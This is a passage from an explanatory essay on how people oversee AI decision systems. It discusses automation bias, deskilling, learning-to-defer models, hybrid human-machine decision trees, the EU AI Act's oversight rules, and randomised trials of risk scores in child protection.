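The rollout therefore shows that operators' behaviour can change greatly within two years, but it doesn't show whether their decisions improved. To find out, the hospital could ask specialists to reread a random sample of scans from each year without seeing the alerts or the original reports. If the radiologists had learned, they would still be rejecting most of the wrong alerts.

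### Losing the skill to review

Deferring to the model can also weaken the reviewer's own judgment over time. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. It examined only colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI, and compared the three months before the centres introduced it with the three months after.

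Before doctors started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they started using it, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. They may have become used to waiting for the software to point things out.

The result is a warning, but it needs confirmation because the study was observational and other changes could have contributed. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that takes years to acquire. The doctors may instead have lost a habit of close attention, which they could recover faster than a skill.

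If something similar happened to the nurse, the hospital would lose the cue. Suppose that after a year of watching the screen, she notices half of the grey patients instead of 70%. She would then spot only 50 of the 100 who will deteriorate, however well she weighed the model's predictions. New nurses might never learn to notice greyness, a possibility that De-Arteaga and colleagues also left open for new staff at the Allegheny County hotline.

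### The Minab school strike

Several of the conditions for useful review seem to have failed together before a strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. The publicly known causes come from press accounts of an unreleased inquiry, so they may be incomplete or wrong. According to those accounts, an analyst's 2019 note never reached the targeting database, the review of targets was compressed, and staff expected Maven, the US military's targeting software, to flag outdated intelligence.

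If the accounts are right, an operator had noticed and recorded something relevant, but it didn't reach the people who needed it. Reviewers who compare a target with an old database entry can confirm only that the two match, like a second nurse who checks the model's prediction against the same chart without seeing the patient.

The staff also misunderstood what the software did. They had to realise that it lacked a check, whereas the nurse on the new ward has to realise that the model lacks a cue. Such a mistake can make an otherwise effective review fail. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of the outdated entries when she examines every entry carefully. If she examines only one entry in four because she believes the software has already checked for outdated ones, she catches 20%.

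More time might not have prevented the strike. It would have helped only if someone had used it to check sources outside the database, such as recent images or analysts' notes. People who think the software has already checked the age of the intelligence have little reason to do so. All of this can happen even when the software recognises objects correctly, so better recognition accuracy would not have supplied the missing note.

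Palantir, which builds Maven Smart System, later introduced tools for reviewing targets again. Such a tool could prompt a new check whenever an entry passes a certain age. But it can't retrieve a note that nobody has entered, so the value of a second review depends on whether the reviewer consults other sources.

### What EU law asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

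These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses the Act lists, including some in courts and policing, and the later one is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, so it would not govern a targeting system like Maven.

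Morey, Rayo and Woods object in AI Frontiers that Article 14 calls for oversight without examining how AI affects the overseer's decisions. This is a little harsh, since Article 14 names automation bias. But being aware of a bias doesn't remove it, and Article 14 doesn't require the overseer to have any information that the system lacks. A hospital overseer who sees only the vital signs and the score could satisfy every item on the list without knowing that a patient is grey.

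The researchers would instead test people and software together, on cases where the software does well, moderately and badly. The radiology experiment supports this, because understanding the AI's limits was not enough to make its predictions useful to the radiologists on average.

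## Which ways of dividing the work let the operator's knowledge count?

The way the hospital divides the work determines whether the nurse's knowledge that a patient looks grey affects the decision. The system might select which patients she assesses, or she might judge every patient before the model's output can affect the decision. If she and the model both contribute to each decision, the effect of her knowledge also depends on what she knows about the model and what the software shows her.

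### Letting the system hand over cases

One option is deferral, in which the system decides some cases itself and hands the rest to an operator, a division that the radiology results favoured for most cases. In learning to defer, developers train the model together with the rule for handing over cases. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) gives a general objective, which for a single operator is

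$$\min_{h,\,r}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(1-r(X))\,\ell(h(X),Y) + r(X)\,\ell(M,Y)\big]$$

Here r(X) is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it decides. The model's decision is h(X), the operator's is M, and ℓ is the cost of a mistake. If all mistakes cost the same, the best rule is to compare two probabilities. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) contains a proof that the system should defer when

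$$P(M = Y \mid X = x) > \max_y P(Y = y \mid X = x)$$

The left side is how often the operator is right about cases with these recorded inputs, and the right side is how often the best single guess is right.

An unrecorded cue can raise the left side, so the rule can learn that a certain kind of patient is worth sending to a nurse, even with no information about what she sees. But the rule can't separate patients of the same kind. Everyone with normal vital signs has the same x, so the system must defer all of them, none of them or a random selection. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) acknowledges that an expert may have information that the model lacks, for example because of privacy rules, and describes deciding when to defer without that information as "the hard task".

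The choice of ℓ can matter more than the training method. Suppose we count each of the nurse's calls on the new ward as a prediction that the patient will deteriorate. With her imperfect eyesight, she is right for 77.8% of patients with normal vital signs. A system that predicts that none of them will deteriorate is right for 88.5%, so a rule that treats all mistakes alike would never defer to her. Even with perfect eyesight, she would be right for only 83.5%, and the rule still wouldn't defer to her.

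The ward's actual costs lead to the opposite conclusion. Per 1,000 of these patients, her calls are worth 465C and the corrected model's are worth 150C, where C is the cost of a doctor's visit. The system should therefore defer all 1,000 to her if her time costs less than the 315C difference.

A nurse may not have time to formally assess all 1,000 patients. If she can assess 250, the system has to choose them at random, and she will call a doctor for about 18 of the 115 patients who are going to deteriorate. If she instead sees all the patients on her rounds and can call whenever one looks grey, she will call for about 72 of the 115, even though her eyesight is no better. A ward that uses deferral therefore also needs to let whoever sees a patient start an override, including for patients the system has not deferred.

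These overrides also provide evidence that the system can't collect on its own. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies systems that pay for experts' answers and learn as they go. Such a system generally gets no data on how well an expert would have done on a case it didn't send them. If it starts out sending the nurse no patients with normal vital signs, it may never get the data to show that the nurse is good at assessing them.

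### Asking for the human judgment first

Another option is to have a person judge every case before seeing any output. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose a simple procedure for yes-or-no decisions:

1. A person and a machine decide independently.
2. If they agree, their decision is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person decides.

At least one person has therefore approved every final decision. If people are right with probability $p_H$, the machine is right with probability $p_M$, and their mistakes are unrelated, the tree's accuracy is

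$$p_H\,p_M + p_H^2\,(1-p_M) + (1-p_H)\,p_M\,p_H$$

The first term covers cases where the first person and the machine are both right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person sides with that one. If each person is right 70% of the time and the machine 80%, the tree is right 82.6% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a majority vote among three such people. The tree also uses fewer people, an average of 1.38 per case, compared with 2.42 for a vote that stops once two people agree.

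Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six sets of past decisions, two about skin cancer, two about geopolitical forecasts, and the others about deepfake videos and criminal rearrests. The tree was more accurate than a majority vote in all six, by between 2.3 and 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. But the machine alone was more accurate than the tree in every set. The tree beats the machine in the example because the people's mistakes are unrelated to the machine's, whereas the people and machines in the real data agreed more often than their accuracy alone would explain.

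The results therefore support the tree mainly where a person has to approve each decision anyway. They also provide little evidence about unrecorded cues. In the skin cancer sets, for example, people and machines judged the same kind of images.

The nurse's new ward shows what such a cue might add. Suppose that two nurses with the same imperfect eyesight use the tree, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The model's output is the same for every patient with normal vital signs, so it acts as a fixed vote. Per 1,000 of these patients, before counting the nurses' time:

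| Arrangement | Who must see greyness for a call | Calls | Calls for patients about to deteriorate | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One nurse, no model | The nurse | 250 | 72 | 465C |
| Tree with the uncorrected model (3.9%, no call) | Both nurses | 130 | 49 | 362C |
| Tree with the corrected model (11.5%, call) | Either nurse | 370 | 94 | 569C |

With the uncorrected model, the tree does worse than one nurse working alone, because a second nurse has to confirm every call. The outdated model does harm here even if neither nurse sees its output. With the corrected model, the second nurse catches some of the patients the first one missed. She has to look at 750 patients, which comes to only about 38C at 0.05C per look. The gain would be smaller if the nurses tended to miss the same patients, which is likely if they trained together.

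Berger and colleagues see this dependence on the machine's vote as an advantage because an organisation can adjust the threshold at which the machine votes yes. A cancer clinic might set it low so that a single worried doctor is enough. This works as long as someone notices when the threshold no longer suits the patients.

Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, also start with the expert's own judgment, but their system then gives advice only if the expected benefit is large enough. It estimates that benefit from how likely the advice is to be right, how likely this particular expert is to accept it, and how much time the expert will lose thinking about a disagreement.

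For a grey patient on the new ward, silence would be better than a reassuring 3.9%. But the system would have to learn from past outcomes that the nurse tends to be right when she disagrees with the model about such patients, and a ward that has just started using it has no such record. The tests combined real data with simulated experts, so they don't show how working doctors or nurses would respond to a system that is sometimes silent. Staff might, for instance, take silence as agreement.

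### Telling operators what the model cannot see

An easier change is to tell operators which cues the model lacks. Holstein and colleagues tested this with 664 people in the United States, recruited online to predict house prices. Each participant saw eight facts about a house and the price predicted by a model that used only five of those facts. The model lacked the rating of the house's materials and finish, the number of full bathrooms and the type of heating.

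One group received no information about what the model lacked. A second received one message at the start listing the three missing facts, and a third received that message plus a reminder beside every house. All participants practised on 12 houses, learning the real price after each guess, then predicted prices for 12 more without feedback.

In every group, participants' predictions were closer to the real price than the model's, by about $17,800 on average. The reminders did not significantly improve accuracy, but they changed how people used the model. Participants with a lot of experience browsing homes tended to rely less on the model, and some dismissed it because it lacked information. With constant reminders, they were more likely to start from the model's prediction and adjust it for the missing facts.

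The single message made less experienced participants less accurate. Holstein and colleagues suggest that knowing something was missing led them to adjust their predictions unhelpfully, and that the constant reminders prevented this by showing which facts to consider.

An operator who knows only that the model lacks a cue may also give that cue too much weight. Heating was one of the best predictors of price on its own, but adding it to the model improved accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for materials and finish. From facts such as the year of construction, the model could already infer most of what heating would have added. Similarly, the nurse would need to know how much greyness adds once the vital signs are known.

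Participants could probably work out the useful facts without help, because there were only eight facts and participants got feedback during practice. Reminders might matter more on a ward with hundreds of measurements. The experiment also presented the missing facts as values in a table, whereas a nurse first has to notice that a patient is grey.

Practice may help operators use knowledge that the AI lacks. *Training Towards Critical Use* (2023) describes a randomised online experiment in which novices practised screening reports of child maltreatment with an AI's predictions. The cases included written accounts that the AI had not used. After practice, the novices' disagreements with the AI resembled those of experienced workers, and their explanations showed that they had used the accounts to decide when to rely on it.

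The researchers chose this measure because such work often has no outcome that matches both what the AI predicts and what the worker wants to achieve. The Allegheny County hotline has the same problem, which is a good reason not to grade trainees against the model's target. But a novice who disagrees with the AI as an experienced worker would can still be wrong, and novices could learn experienced workers' mistakes along with their skills.

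### Combining two judgments safely

Letting an operator override a model improves accuracy only if the overrides fix more mistakes than they create. Suppose a model is right in 700 of 1,000 cases and an operator corrects 40% of its 300 mistakes. For her overrides to improve accuracy, she must change fewer than 120 of the 700 correct answers, or about 17%, to wrong ones. If the model is right in 900 cases and she still corrects 40% of its mistakes, that limit falls to 40 of 900, or about 4%.

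People may also become less willing to correct a model that far outperforms them, which Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) call a "dominance trap" in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, an analysis of seven clinical case studies. They also found that people and AI together can still do better than either alone even when people show some automation bias, provided that the two make different mistakes.

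Operators often don't know how good a model is for the cases in front of them. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, examine when someone in this position can use a model's estimate and still be sure of doing better on average. Suppose the nurse and the model each estimate how ill a patient is. She knows how accurate her own estimates are, and she can see how often the model's resemble hers, but she doesn't know how closely the model's follow the truth. The rule they study is

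$$\text{new estimate} = \phi_H + b\,r$$

Here $\phi_H$ is her estimate, and r is the model's estimate minus the one she would expect from it, given her own. The weight b is small and positive. The rule helps if r tends to point from her estimate towards the truth.

This happens when the model's errors are negatively correlated with the nurse's, meaning the model tends to be too high when she is too low. A surprisingly high estimate from the model is then a sign that she should raise hers. She only needs to assume that the model's estimates have some minimum relationship to the truth. The same is true when the model's errors are unrelated to hers.

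If the errors are positively correlated, the model tends to be too high when she is too high. Some of the agreement between them is then a shared mistake, and r can point the wrong way. Byun and Wilder show that a guaranteed improvement is possible only if

$$\gamma < \delta\,(1-\rho^2)$$

where γ is the largest covariance between the two errors that she considers possible, δ is the smallest covariance between the model's estimate and the truth, and ρ is the correlation between her own estimate and the truth. If δ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.6, γ has to be below 0.32. If she is more accurate, with a ρ of 0.9, it has to be below 0.095. A skilled operator therefore has less room to benefit safely from a model that shares her mistakes. If she knew exactly how good the model was, she could benefit from any new information in its estimates.

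Byun and Wilder compared predictions from people and language models on forecasting and social science questions and found that the people's errors were positively correlated with the models' errors. Asking the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't consistently remove it.

The nurse's model gives the same estimate for every patient with normal vital signs, so it can help only in comparing patients whose vital signs differ. In those comparisons, a nurse who forms her opinion from the monitor will probably share more of the model's errors than one who looks at the patient first. That would be a reason to keep her judgment and the model's estimate separate until both are complete, although Byun and Wilder did not test this.

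### Showing facts instead of a verdict

Software can also highlight a few facts about each case and leave the judgment to the operator, without offering a prediction. Guo and Spiess (2026) study such algorithms in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*. For one patient, the software might show a nurse a falling blood pressure, and for another, a new drug. The nurse can check each fact and also consider how pale the patient looks, without wondering whether a score already includes it.

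Her conclusion depends on how she interprets the missing facts. Suppose the software shows a fast pulse but not the temperature. A sophisticated reader, in Guo and Spiess's terms, infers that the temperature is probably normal, because the software would have shown a fever. A naive reader ignores why the software selected those facts and assumes whatever temperature usually goes with a fast pulse, which may be raised. A selection designed for sophisticated readers can badly mislead naive ones, and finding the best such selection can take an impractical amount of computing. Guo and Spiess therefore recommend designing for naive readers.

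A simulation tested the idea with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul, but no people took part. Choosing up to ten facts separately for each home reduced the simulated reader's losses by more than half, compared with showing the same facts for every home. It even worked better than showing all 43 available facts, because extra information can mislead a reader who interprets it imperfectly. In the nursing study in the previous section, however, highlighted notes had little influence when a prediction appeared beside them, so highlighting may work only if it replaces the prediction.

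### A field experiment in child protection

The studies of these designs relied on mathematics, simulations, past decisions or online participants. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports the test closest to real operation, a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five child-protection workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the teams could also see a score, similar to Allegheny County's, that predicted a child's removal from home.

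The score relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection. It did not include the current allegation, partly because the text of new reports never reached the servers that calculated the score. A worker read the allegation aloud before the team looked at the score. The workers therefore had a cue that the model lacked, knew that the model lacked it, and were free to decide as they saw fit. Their training included examples of why they shouldn't rely on the score alone, such as a clear allegation of sexual abuse about a child with no history.

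The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Grimon and Mills linked them to hospital records from the whole state, so the main outcomes did not depend on the agency's own decisions:

| Outcome | Without the score | With the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of hospital visits that suggest maltreatment (standard deviations) | 0 | −0.05 | 0.046 |
| Hospital visits for injuries, per 100 children | 16.6 | 13.2 | 0.068 |
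| Children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.004 |

The 21% fall in injuries is large, but chance could plausibly explain it. The researchers chose the six types of hospital visit in the index before the trial, but they did not decide in advance how to combine them or plan the analysis of the worst 1%. The trial found no clear change in how often people reported the same children again or in how many children the authorities removed from home. It was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

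With the score, the workers didn't investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores, but they seem to have chosen better which children to investigate. When the team had seen the score, the children they decided not to investigate went on to have fewer worrying hospital visits. Among the children they did investigate, investigators found injuries in about 11%, compared with 6% without the score.

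Judging from the teams' notes, the score may have helped by saving them the work of piecing together a family's history, leaving them more time to think about the allegation. When they had the score, they were somewhat more likely to mention siblings and custody, and to use words such as "new" and "prior" that compare the current report with the family's past. The benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases, including those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. But Grimon and Mills can't rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded workers to consider the history.

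The score may also have reduced unnecessary investigations of Black children. Teams without it were far more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores, while teams with it investigated the two groups at about the same rate. The result is encouraging but uncertain, because the trial included only 170 Black children.

Grimon and Mills conclude that workers who had the algorithm's score did better than either workers or the algorithm would have done alone. The randomised trial compared them directly with workers who didn't have the score. The evidence that they did better than the algorithm is weaker. The law didn't allow the algorithm to decide by itself, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, using assumptions that favoured the algorithm.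 Under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, workers with the score still did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance.

The trial also didn't test a version of the score that included the allegation, so although it shows that a model can help people who have a cue of their own, it doesn't show that keeping the cue out of the model was an advantage. Grimon and Mills suggest that leaving it out may have helped by reminding workers that their own judgment mattered. The group discussions could also have contributed, and a nurse deciding alone at night would not have those.

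In a second randomised trial, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors saw a risk score alongside the usual case records. Supervisors with the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Unlike the Colorado teams, they intervened more where the score was highest, so the improvement could have come largely from following the model. Fewer reports are also harder to interpret than fewer injuries, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the family that people were reporting.
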